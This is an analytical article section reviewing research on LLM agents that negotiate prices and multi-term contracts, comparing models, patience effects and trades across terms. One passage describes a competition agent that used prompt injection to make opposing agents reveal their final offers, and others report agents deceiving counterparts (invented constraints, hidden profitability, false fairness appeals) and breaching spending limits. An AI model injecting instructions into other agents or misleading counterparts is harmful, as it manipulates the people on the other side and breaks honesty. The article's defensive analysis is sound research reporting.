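A second explanation is that agents treat their budget as a target. Deng and colleagues noticed this in 2024, and it still happens with small models. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes an untrained Qwen3-30B buyer with $56 to spend on a $70 product. It opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it immediately offered its full $56. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model had a target price of $209 for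 an item listed at $275. It opened at $209, which left it no room to bargain, and ended up paying the full $275.

This explains why agents with large budgets get poor prices, but it doesn't explain well why agents go over budget, because an agent that aims for $56 should stop at $56.

Agents may lose track of the limit as the conversation goes on. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50, and eight turns later it recommended headphones for $349. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) ran 4,416 trials with 12 models and found that they followed prohibitions less reliably as conversations got longer, but kept following instructions to do something. "Never pay more than $122" is a prohibition, so it might be safer to write "before accepting, confirm that the price is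 $122 or less".

A model can also break a limit that it remembers. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), researchers repeatedly pressed models to improve a research proposal. The models could restate the original constraints almost perfectly even when their proposals no longer met them. In a transcript from *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), a GPT-4o buyer gave its budget for an apartment as about $1,530, said it was willing to "stretch" that figure, and later offered $2,450. The buyer clearly remembered its budget but may have treated it as flexible, which would be reasonable if its instructions allowed that.

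The first three of these experiments didn't involve bargaining, and most of the negotiations in this literature last ten rounds or fewer. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to explain most breaches, especially when every prompt repeats the limit.

Some agents get the arithmetic wrong. GPT-4o-mini never broke its limit in the price test by Zhang and colleagues, where it only had to compare two numbers. In the supply contracts, where the buyer had to estimate its revenue from uncertain demand, one side accepted an expected loss in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations. In nearly four fifths of the bad contracts in that study, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue.

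Bad arithmetic can't fully explain the breaches, because GPT-4.1 had to make the same simple comparison against every buyer but failed much more often against o3. Most likely, agents settle too early because they are agreeable and treat the budget as a target, and they exceed their limits because of miscalculation and pressure. A good test would be to show an agent its calculated gain before every decision, which should prevent breaches caused by bad arithmetic. In any that remained, the agent would be accepting a loss it could see.

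### Limits in code, and what they miss

A firm can prevent a breach without knowing its cause. The agents in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* were told to check every deal, and some still accepted losses. A program that compared each price with the agent's limit would have blocked all of those deals. This check is easier when agents accept with a structured command than when they bargain in prose.

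Code can also stop an agent from taking back its offers. In the freight experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a language model that set its own prices took back an offer 2.64 times per negotiation on average, while the formula never did. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* concludes that prompts are enough for the stronger models and that weaker ones need an outside check. But a single large error can be expensive, so it makes sense to check strong models too.

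Besides a limit check, the program needs the listed price as a ceiling to prevent overpayment and a rule for leaving to prevent endless haggling. For example, it could end the negotiation once the seller has repeated a price above the limit three times. That rule will sometimes end a negotiation that could have succeeded, because sellers bluff about their final price.

Bad clauses are harder to catch. Suppose the seller's agent agrees to $108 for fast delivery and accepts a penalty of $4 per unit for each day the parts are late. The program calculates a gain of $13 a unit and approves the contract. If the parts arrive five days late, the seller pays a penalty of $20 a unit and loses $7. Some terms are unacceptable at any price, so *PieArena* (2026) requires an agreement to avoid each party's deal-breakers as well as beat its best alternative. A program can enforce a deal-breaker only if the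 principal has listed it.

The limit itself may also be wrong. Suppose the buyer sets a single spending cap of $126, which is what the package with both extras is worth to it. The program would let the agent pay $125 for the basic package, which is worth only $110. Limits also go out of date. If another supplier offers the same fast-delivery package at $104, the buyer shouldn't pay this seller more than that, but a program that still has the old limit would approve $120.

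## What decides who gets the better price?

If both agents keep to their limits, they can agree on any price from $95 to $122 for the fast-delivery package. In Rubinstein's model, the price within that range depends on who makes the first offer and on each side's patience, the fraction of its value that a share keeps after a round of delay. Different patience levels give very different prices:

| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Price if the buyer opens | Price if the seller opens |
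|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $107.79 | $109.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | $96.69 | $99.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | $117.78 | $120.31 |

When both sides are equally patient, making the first offer is worth only $1.42. The price is $21 higher when the seller is patient and the buyer is impatient than when it's the other way around, because the impatient side would rather take a poor deal now than wait for a better one.

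The formula works only if each agent knows the other's limit and patience. Suppose the seller opens, both sides have a patience of 0.9, and the seller thinks the buyer values fast delivery at either $122 or $104. The right price is $109.21 for the first buyer and $99.74 for the second. The second buyer would refuse $109.21, but asking for $99.74 would give the first buyer an extra $9.47. The first buyer also has a reason to refuse $109.21 and act like the second, so the seller can't tell from a refusal whether the buyer can't pay or is bluffing.

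Programs also lose little by bargaining for another round, since a round takes seconds. If neither side loses anything from delay, the theory allows any division of the surplus. An agent's patience then depends mostly on what its principal writes in the prompt.

### A comparison with rational play

*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the supply-contract study from the previous section, tested agents in a game with private information. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate two terms, the quantity and the total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each agent's prompt states how patient both sides are.

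An unsold unit loses $30 and an extra sale earns $30, so the best quantity is the average demand. At that quantity, the paper's formulas give about $2,161 of expected profit to share when demand is high and $961 when it is low. A buyer with high demand would therefore want the seller to think its demand is low, because the seller would then expect less from it.

Rational players would settle within two rounds. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, it makes an offer that suits a high-demand buyer. A low-demand buyer rejects this and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. When buyers are impatient, a low-demand buyer that opens has to order slightly fewer than 40 units to prove that its demand is low, since a high-demand buyer would lose more by ordering so few. Rational play would average 1.25 rounds across all conditions. The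 researchers derived the solution for buyer-opening games themselves and don't claim that it is the only rational one.

The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each model played 240 negotiations against a copy of itself:

| Model | Average rounds | Efficiency | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 98.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.43 | 94.0% | 41.9% |
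| GPT-4o-mini | 3.40 | 84.6% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.31 | 99.8% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.11 | 99.1% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.45 | 98.7% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.75 | 98.7% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.26 | 96.1% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.48 | 89.8% | 52.7% |

The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. Together, the two sides averaged 95.4% of the best possible total profit, with failed negotiations counted as zero. Most of the shortfall came from deals that were profitable for both sides but had the wrong quantity. Failed negotiations accounted for about a quarter of the shortfall and loss-making contracts for about an eighth.

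The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice as many as rational players would. Sellers who made the first offer proposed about 60 units, halfway between the two possible demands. Buyers who made the first offer proposed close to the right quantity, at 78 units for high demand and 42 for low, and then spent extra rounds haggling over the payment.

If delay had reduced profit at the rate given in the prompts, it would have removed between 21% and 34% of the best possible profit, depending on how patient the two sides were. Qwen3-Max would have kept only 51% of the best possible profit and Gemini 2.5 Flash 79%, although their deals were equally efficient before subtracting the cost of delay. A firm whose agents finish in a minute can mostly ignore this loss, but it matters more if someone has to approve every counterproposal.

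The last column varies far more than the others. Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2 made almost equally efficient contracts, but buyers got 91% of the profit with one model and 38% with the other, a difference that a principal who looked only at efficiency would miss.

### Patience and the first offer

The agents responded to patience, but much less than rational players would. These are the average results for the nine models:

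| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer's share, rational players | Buyer's share, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% |

In theory, lowering the buyer's patience from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved its share, but it made almost no difference. Larger gaps in patience mattered, but the split stayed much closer to even than the theory predicts.

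*When LLM Agents Negotiate* calls patience the strongest influence on who gets the surplus and credits it with 90% of the explained variation. But the four factors in that calculation together explain only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience alone explains 14%. The calculation also groups the models into three levels of capability, regardless of which company made them. This obscures the largest differences in the table of models, since Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2 are both in the top level.

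However, the choice among the nine models explains about 20% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience about 10%, according to a rough estimate from the published averages. Nearly two thirds of the model effect comes from Qwen3-Max alone, so patience may well matter more than the choice among the other eight.

A principal can also give its agent a patience figure that differs from its true one. The researchers tested three patience settings for each side. When delay hurt the principal only a little (a true patience of 0.9), all nine models did best on average as sellers with the true figure. As buyers, five of the nine did better with a lower figure. GPT-4o-mini gained $278 per negotiation this way and GPT-5-mini gained $234. When delay hurt the principal more (a true patience of 0.7), seven of the nine models did best as sellers with an exaggerated patience of 0.9.

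These gains are probably overstated. The researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, which makes that setting look better than it is. The other agent's prompt also stated the false patience figure as fact, so that agent always believed the bluff. In a real negotiation, the bluffing agent would have to convince the other side that it could wait.

Removing every mention of patience and delay from the prompts lengthened negotiations from 3.4 rounds to 4.0 but had no clear effect on efficiency. The Qwen models still favoured the buyer most and the OpenAI models least, so the differences between the companies' models don't depend on the patience figures.

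Making the first offer hardly mattered. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. That 1.3-point difference is smaller than the gap of about 5 points that Rubinstein's formula gives when both sides have a patience of 0.9.

The size of the first offer may matter more than who makes it. When the buyer opened, the correlation between its first proposed payment and the final payment was 0.69 for high-demand buyers and 0.63 for low-demand buyers. This doesn't prove that a low first offer causes a better price, because a model that opens low may also hold out longer.

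Speed can matter much more when several sellers compete for the same buyer. Microsoft researchers tested this in 2025 with Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where customers' agents deal with the agents of many businesses. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. In the parts order, a buyer's agent with this habit might accept $115 from the first supplier to reply, even though another would have offered $104 a moment later. The simplest remedy is to have the program collect all the offers before showing any to the model.

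### Does the stronger model get the better price?

When two OpenAI models met, the stronger one did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 got 52.3% of the surplus when it bought from GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini got 35.2% when it bought from GPT-5.2. As the seller in these pairings, GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average and GPT-5-mini earned $680. GPT-5.2 also held out 0.43 rounds longer as the seller.

Capability is a worse guide when the models come from different companies. The study paired the three companies' flagships in every combination, with 240 negotiations for each. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus:

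| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max did poorly as a seller, keeping 34% of the surplus against GPT-5.2, 21% against Gemini 3 Pro and 9% against itself. But it was the best buyer of the three models, getting a larger share than the other two from every seller.

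*When LLM Agents Negotiate* instead describes Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest in pairings between companies, partly because its buyers averaged 66.7% of the surplus and Qwen3-Max's averaged 60.2%. But those averages exclude each model's games against itself, so Gemini 3 Pro's includes buying from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, and Qwen3-Max's doesn't. When the two are compared as buyers facing the same seller, Qwen3-Max does better. However, Qwen3-Max took longer than Gemini 3 Pro to buy from GPT-5.2 (4.1 rounds against 3.8), so part of its advantage would disappear if delay were heavily penalized.

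The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they bargain. Gemini 3 Pro's first offers claimed between 82% and 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2's reasoning focused more on fair splits and covering its costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its cost, which works badly when the buyer would pay much more. In the parts order, a seller that added 5% to its cost would ask $99.75 for fast delivery, leaving the buyer $22.25 of the $27 surplus. Qwen3-Max wrote down little of its reasoning, so it is less clear why it buys so well.

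In a variation where the retail price was $120 instead of $60, GPT-4o-mini earned an average of $2,782 as the buyer, while GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. GPT-4o-mini earned more even though it failed to reach a deal 15.4% of the time and 11.8% of its deals lost money for one side. The researchers take this as a sign that a firm won't necessarily earn more by using a more capable model as its buyer.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 never negotiated with each other. Each model bought only from another copy of itself. A buyer can earn more because it negotiates better or because the seller negotiates worse, and there is good reason to suspect a weaker seller here. In the deals where neither side lost money, GPT-4o-mini sellers earned $1,699 and GPT-5.2 sellers earned $2,823.

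The loss-making deals support the same conclusion. GPT-4o-mini's buyers averaged $3,349 in the deals that were profitable for both sides. Those deals made up about three quarters of all its negotiations, so they contribute about $2,500 to the average over all negotiations. If failed negotiations count as zero, the remaining $280 or so must come from the loss-making deals, which means buyers earned about $2,800 on average in those deals. The seller must therefore have lost money in many of them.

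The result also appears only at the higher retail price, $120. At $60, the two models' buyers got almost the same share of the surplus, and GPT-4o-mini's buyers accepted a loss in about a third of their deals. Showing that GPT-4o-mini is the better buyer at $120 would require testing both models against the same seller.

In TERMS-Bench, where every model faced the same opponent, GPT-4o-mini came last. So a stronger model usually gets a better price, especially when both models come from the same company, but a flagship model can still have a serious weakness in one role. A firm that sells should test a model as a seller, because its results as a buyer are a poor guide to how well it sells.

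More reasoning does not improve the price an agent gets the way a better model does. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high for both buyer and seller shortened the average negotiation from 2.95 rounds to 2.53. The buyer's share fell from 41.4% to 36.5%, but that difference could be due to chance.

These models are about a year old, and the study included none from Anthropic. The companies have since released GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Qwen4-Max, so the rankings may have changed. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports a newer comparison of five leading models, which Yale publicised on 5 December 2026. Yale promises some of the clearest answers yet about which model wins and why, but its announcement does not name the models or the winner.

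### How much does the wording matter?

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested whether messages affect the price by repeating its main experiment with numbers only. The agents could make, accept and reject offers, but they couldn't explain or argue. Agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and efficiency from 95.4% to 92.8%, so talking helped a little.

The buyer's share barely moved on average across the models, but it changed a lot for some. It rose from 39.8% to 64.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini, so these models' sellers had been getting better prices by talking. It fell by 4 to 6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and showed no clear change for the other five models. GPT-5.2's tendency to favour sellers and Qwen3-Max's tendency to favour buyers therefore come from the offers they make and accept, not from persuasion.

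When the agents could talk, they often appealed to fairness. A language model compared their messages with their private reasoning and found that in 56.5% of turns, an agent appealed to fairness while reasoning only about its own gain. It also found that agents hid how profitable a deal was for them in 14.1% of turns and invented constraints in 9.4%. No one checked these labels by hand, and an agent that calls its offer fair isn't necessarily lying, but a principal shouldn't read much into the other agent's claim that a price is fair.

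High-demand buyers pretended to have low demand in about 14% of their turns, and stronger models did so more often. Theory predicts this bluffing, but it also predicts that impatient buyers should bluff the most, because a patient seller can push them hardest on price once it knows their demand. Instead, the agents bluffed less when only the buyer was impatient (9% of turns) than when both sides were patient (18%).

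The largest study of wording is a competition run by Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan of MIT with several colleagues. Walsh describes it in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. In February 2025, participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents and practised by bargaining over a used lamp. The finished agents then negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer in a round-robin tournament. OpenAI provided the models. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 286 people wrote prompts and the agents held 182,812 negotiations.

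In general, dominant agents could get better terms when they made a deal, but they caused more negotiations to fail. Warm agents reached more deals. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value, although many participants had expected a ruthless agent to win.

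An agent can combine the two styles. One called "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, and then to use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It did well at reaching deals and claiming value, and it left the other agents with a good impression. In the parts order, an agent could thank the seller for its flexibility and still bid $100.

Warmth may have had an advantage in this competition because the scoring included the impression an agent made on its counterpart. A principal who only wants a low price wouldn't care about that. The participants also chose their own styles, so the people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. A stronger test would change only the tone of a prompt and run both versions against the same opponents. Curhan adds that warmth probably matters less when one side has no good alternative, because that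 side will keep negotiating even if the other is rude.

Warm words can also hurt the agent that receives them, as the TERMS-Bench results suggested. In NegotiationArena (2024), an earlier set of bargaining games for language models, agents that pretended to be desperate improved their payoffs by 20% against GPT-4. A current model may be harder to fool this way. An agent that really is desperate has good reason to hide it, since an impatient side should expect a worse price.

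Some tactics in the competition worked only because the opponents were language models. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, the overall winner, "NegoMate", wrote an analysis of its goals, the importance of each term and the point at which it would walk away. Negotiation teachers have long recommended such preparation, but people rarely have time to do it so thoroughly.

An agent called "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the other side's model in an ordinary message. Its opponents revealed the offers they planned to make, including their final ones, and it became one of the best agents at claiming value. In the parts order, a buyer who learned that the seller would go down to $95 could offer $96 and wait.

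Better instructions to keep the limit secret may not stop this, because the trick works by getting the model to follow someone else's instructions. Keeping the limit out of the prompt and having a separate program check each offer is safer, though the model then bargains without knowing exactly how far it can go. Allowing the agents to exchange only numbers removes the channel for the trick altogether. In the supply-contract study, that would have lowered efficiency by about 3 percentage points, which may be acceptable when the other side is a stranger.

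### Which factors matter most?

The supply-contract study allows a comparison of most of these factors on one scale. The table below converts the changes the study found in the buyer's share into dollars, based on the $27 surplus from fast delivery. Where the study tested a model against several opponents, the figure is an average over them.

| Change | Gain in buyer's share | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
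| Seller uses Qwen3-Max instead of GPT-5.2 | 28.5 points | $7.70 |
| Buyer uses Qwen3-Max instead of GPT-5.2 | 21.5 points | $5.80 |
| Seller's patience is 0.4 instead of 0.9 | 19.4 points | $5.24 |
| Buyer's patience is 0.9 instead of 0.4 | 11.3 points | $3.05 |
| Seller uses GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2 | 10.6 points | $2.85 |
| GPT-5-mini agents exchange only numbers | 9.4 points | $2.54 |
| Seller thinks high demand is 30% likely instead of 70% | 7.1 points | $1.92 |
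| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5-mini | 6.6 points | $1.77 |
| Buyer opens instead of the seller | 1.3 points | $0.35 |

The dollar figures are only illustrative, because the parts order has different terms and a much smaller surplus. Still, the first offer is clearly the least important factor, and the choice of model can matter most. Patience looks less powerful than in the study's headline because a principal can set it for only one side.

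The seller's choices also affect the price more than the buyer's do. This holds for the flagships, the two smaller OpenAI pairings and patience, and Zhu and colleagues found the same with older models and consumer goods. The reason may be that the sellers in these tests differ more in how readily they give discounts than the buyers do in how hard they push for them. If so, a firm with a limited testing budget should test its selling agents first.

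The seller's beliefs about demand also matter. When sellers thought high demand was more likely, they bargained harder, as rational sellers would, and buyers got less. The exception was the Qwen models, whose buyers got about 70% whatever the seller believed. An agent that ignores such information will charge the same price to a customer who badly needs the parts and to one who hardly needs them.

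## Do agents find trades across several terms?

Trading across terms, which negotiation researchers call logrolling, means giving way on terms that matter little to your side and asking for those that matter a lot. The buyer in the earlier parts order did this when it dropped the long warranty and kept fast delivery.

Agents miss the trade if they split every term down the middle. Suppose the parts could arrive in about 18 days with an 18-month warranty, and each compromise had half the cost and half the value of the full extra. The surplus would be $21 instead of $27, because the agents would gain only half of the $7 that fast delivery adds and would lose half of the $5 that the long warranty wastes. Settling one term at a time also works poorly. If the agents discuss only the warranty, the buyer can't get anything in return for giving it up, so it has no reason to.

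*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example with no price, in which two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. The first agent values each book and each ball at 2 points and the hat at nothing. The second values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. If the first takes the books, the second takes the hat and they take one ball each, both score 8 out of a possible 10. If they tossed a coin for the hat, the first agent would win it half the time, and neither would get its 6 points.

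### A car purchase with ten terms

Romain Cosentino and three colleagues at Salesforce tested this skill in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (May 2026). A buyer and a seller negotiated a car's price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service package and accessories. Each side had its own permitted range for the first four terms. The buyer of a sedan, for example, could pay between $20,000 and $45,000.

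A program scored every contract separately for each side. It first turned the contract into 20 numbers between 0 and 1. A price of $35,000 became 0.6 for the buyer, because it is 60% of the way from $20,000 to $45,000. An option such as a luxury interior became 1 if the contract included it and 0 if not. The program then multiplied each number by a weight and added the results. It drew new weights at random for every negotiation, but a higher price always hurt the buyer and helped the seller. It then rescaled the total so that the side's worst permitted contract, which was also its limit, scored 0 and its best scored 1.

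Joint welfare is the sum of the two sides' scores. It is 1 if each side ends up halfway between its worst and best contracts, and it could reach 2 only if one contract were ideal for both.

On each turn, an agent wrote two or three sentences, followed by an offer or an acceptance in JSON. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. In some conditions an agent also received a summary of the other side's priorities, sorted into "critical", "important" and "flexible". There were four conditions, with 100 negotiations in each:

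| Who had the summary | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Joint welfare | No deal | Joint welfare, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 1.051 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 1.075 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 1.105 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 1.120 |

In the third row, where only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. This is the strangest result in the table, because a shrewd seller would have used the summary to charge more for whatever the buyer wanted most. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, and it was almost identical with DeepSeek-R1, at 0.070. The seller's loss is less certain. Based on the published standard errors, a difference that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and with DeepSeek-R1 the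 loss was only 0.016. It is safer to conclude only that the information didn't help the seller.

These scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, joint welfare is 0.95 when neither side has the summary, 0.87 when only the seller has it and 0.99 when both do. However, the failure rates are noisy. Agents without summaries failed 13% of the time in the first experiment and 5% in the second, with the same instructions.

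The agents did find better contracts when both had the information. That second experiment also measured each deal's distance from the nearest efficient contract, on the same 0-to-1 scales. The distance averaged 0.084 without summaries and 0.053 with them, and DeepSeek-R1 improved similarly. Moving to the nearest efficient contract would add at most about 0.12 to joint welfare without summaries and 0.075 with them, though a different efficient contract might add more. So the agents found a fair number of trades, and their clearer failure was that the agent with extra information didn't gain from it.

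### Concessions with nothing in return

Cosentino and colleagues then looked at individual turns to see what had gone wrong. A language model read each agent's private reasoning and listed what the agent thought the other side wanted. The researchers counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the right direction, such as a lower price. Among buyers with the summary, accuracy passed roughly 70% by the middle of the negotiation. The answers were in the prompt, so this accuracy is not very impressive, but it does show that the agents had not ignored the summary. Agents without the summary also did better than chance.

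Two further measures compare each offer with the agent's previous one. The first is how far the offer moves towards what the agent thinks the other side wants:

*c* = the sum of max(0, *d* × Δ) over the features the agent mentions in its reasoning.

Here Δ is the change in a feature, on the 0-to-1 scale, and *d* is +1 if the agent thinks the other side wants more of it and −1 if less. The second measure is how much the agent gains on its own priorities in the same move:

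*g* = the average of *s* × Δ over the agent's own most important features,

where *s* is +1 if the agent wants more of the feature and −1 if it wants less.

Suppose the seller in the parts order has offered the basic package at $110, which gives the seller a gain of $20 and the buyer no gain. The seller believes the buyer wants a lower price and faster delivery, while its own priorities are a high price and a short warranty. Allowed prices run from $80 to $130, so a $5 change counts as 0.1 of the range, and switching to fast delivery counts as 1.

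| Seller's next offer | *c* | *g* | Change for buyer | Change for seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $105, 7 days, 12 months | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | (−0.1 + 0)/2 = −0.05 | +$17 | −$10 |
| $118, 7 days, 12 months | 0 + 1 = 1.0 | (0.16 + 0)/2 = 0.08 | +$4 | +$3 |

Both offers give the buyer fast delivery, but only the second requires something in return. A good negotiator's moves should therefore combine a positive *c* with a positive *g*. In the car negotiations, when an agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, *g* was usually near zero or negative. When only one side had the summary, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. With Qwen3, sellers conceded more than buyers. With DeepSeek-R1, both sides conceded, but buyers sometimes made small gains in the process.

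The second measure is flawed because it gives every priority the same weight. If delivery also counted as one of the seller's priorities, the $118 offer would score (0.16 − 1 + 0)/3 = −0.28, even though it earns the seller $3 more. Changing the car's model or interior moves that feature from 0 to 1, while a $5,000 price change moves the buyer's price feature by only 0.2, so a sensible trade could easily count as a loss.

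The final contracts are better evidence. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers that gave up their choice of model or interior didn't get a much higher price in return. Their prices differed by less than $1,000 on average from those of sellers that got their choice.

### The pull of the first price

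If the agents were trading well, a buyer for which price mattered a lot should have paid less and given up more on other terms. Across 123 sedan negotiations, the final price had little relation to how much price mattered to either side, and was much more closely related to the first price proposed.

Cosentino and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. That may well be right, but part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. The sample prompts sort an agent's own priorities into the same three groups and don't show the weights. Agents with price weights of 0.65 and 0.95 would both read that price is "critical", so there is little reason to expect them to bargain differently. The correlation doesn't prove cause, as with the first offers in the supply-contract study. A better test would give the agents the same preferences and vary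 only the opening price.

A later study gives mixed evidence on whether opening with specific terms leads to better deals. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers in a similar setting. After training, the 12-billion-parameter version named specific terms in its first message in 77% of negotiations, up from 2%, and got better deals. But the 4.5-billion-parameter version, trained with the same settings, improved the most while naming specific terms in its first message in only 21% of negotiations, so specific openings can't fully explain the improvement.

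### Making agents plan a trade

In their second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues tested whether agents would trade better if they had to spell out each exchange. Before every offer, an agent had to fill in a short plan that named something to concede, something to demand in return and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

| Condition, Qwen3 | Distance from efficient, no plan | Distance with plan | No deal, no plan | No deal with plan |
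|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summaries | 0.084 | 0.095 | 5% | 5% |
| Both have summaries | 0.053 | 0.058 | 13% | 20% |

The plan didn't make the contracts more efficient. DeepSeek-R1's results were also about the same with or without it. The increase in failed negotiations from 13% to 20% could easily be due to chance.

One transcript shows how two reasonable plans can conflict. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then planned to include the accessories and demand that the allowance return to $5,000. Each message contained a sensible trade, but the seller's reversed half of the buyer's, and the agents were no closer to a deal. The seller could have answered the buyer's proposal directly, for instance by accepting the $7,000 allowance in return for a larger down payment.

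The agents also already had much of this advice. Their ordinary prompts included advice to concede on flexible items to win on critical ones, and the summary came with an instruction never to give up something the other side valued without getting something in return. Turning that advice into a form to fill in may therefore not have added much.

### Was the test too hard?

The summary of priorities was coarse. In the parts order, it might show that delivery is important to the buyer and the warranty is flexible. That is enough to pick the right package, but not to decide whether to add $6 or $12 to the price. The coarse summary would therefore explain why a seller undercharged, but not why the car sellers charged roughly nothing when they gave up the model or interior.

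The instructions may have had more to do with it. The prompts said that making a deal was important and that "any deal above your reservation value is better than no deal". The reservation value was set at the worst permitted contract, so almost any contract beat it. An agent that follows those instructions has little reason to hold out, so the experiment partly measures how well the models follow instructions. Sellers might bargain harder if agents were rewarded only for their own score.

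*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of missing numbers by giving every agent an exact points table. The agents negotiated five terms with five levels each, which allowed 3,125 contracts. Two of the terms offered good trades. On another, both sides wanted the same level and only had to notice that they agreed. The paper doesn't name the two model families it used.

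The agents reached agreement in 154 of 160 negotiations, but only one of those deals was efficient. Efficiency is a strict standard that a contract can narrowly miss, but the average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available. A contract picked at random from those both sides would accept would have lost 24.1%, so bargaining avoided only about 15% of that loss. On the term where both sides wanted the same thing, the agents chose the best level in 23.4% of deals, about as often as a random choice would.

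Dishonesty wasn't the main cause of the lost value. Agents told to describe their priorities truthfully lost 19.5% of the joint value, while agents allowed to mislead lost 21.6%, and that gap could be chance. More accurate beliefs about the other side went with only slightly better deals. The half of the negotiations with the more accurate beliefs lost 20.0%, and the other half lost 21.3%. This fits the earlier result from price bargaining, where GPT-4o-mini had nearly perfect information and still played badly.

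Li and colleagues also found that the model reading the transcripts tended to attribute its own priorities to the negotiators. They gave it the same transcript twice and changed only its points table. It identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched that negotiator's, and 51.6% when its table was reversed. In the parts order, a buyer's agent with this bias might infer that fast delivery matters most to the seller too, and offer far too much for it.

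### Stronger models, better trades?

The best counterevidence comes from *PieArena*, which used a job-offer exercise from business school courses. Two copies of the same model had up to six rounds to agree on several terms, and each model played 20 times. The researchers also ran the exercise with an added system that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned goals and tactics for each round. The table shows the average share of the maximum surplus that the two sides created together:

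| Model | Model alone | With tracking and planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

GPT-5 can find trades across terms. Claude Opus 4.5 scored surprisingly low for a model that was its company's flagship, and the added system raised its score by about 10 points. Planning therefore helped here, although it didn't in the car purchase. One likely reason is that this system tracked the whole negotiation, while the give-and-ask form covered one exchange at a time. The models and exercises also differ, so this is only a guess.

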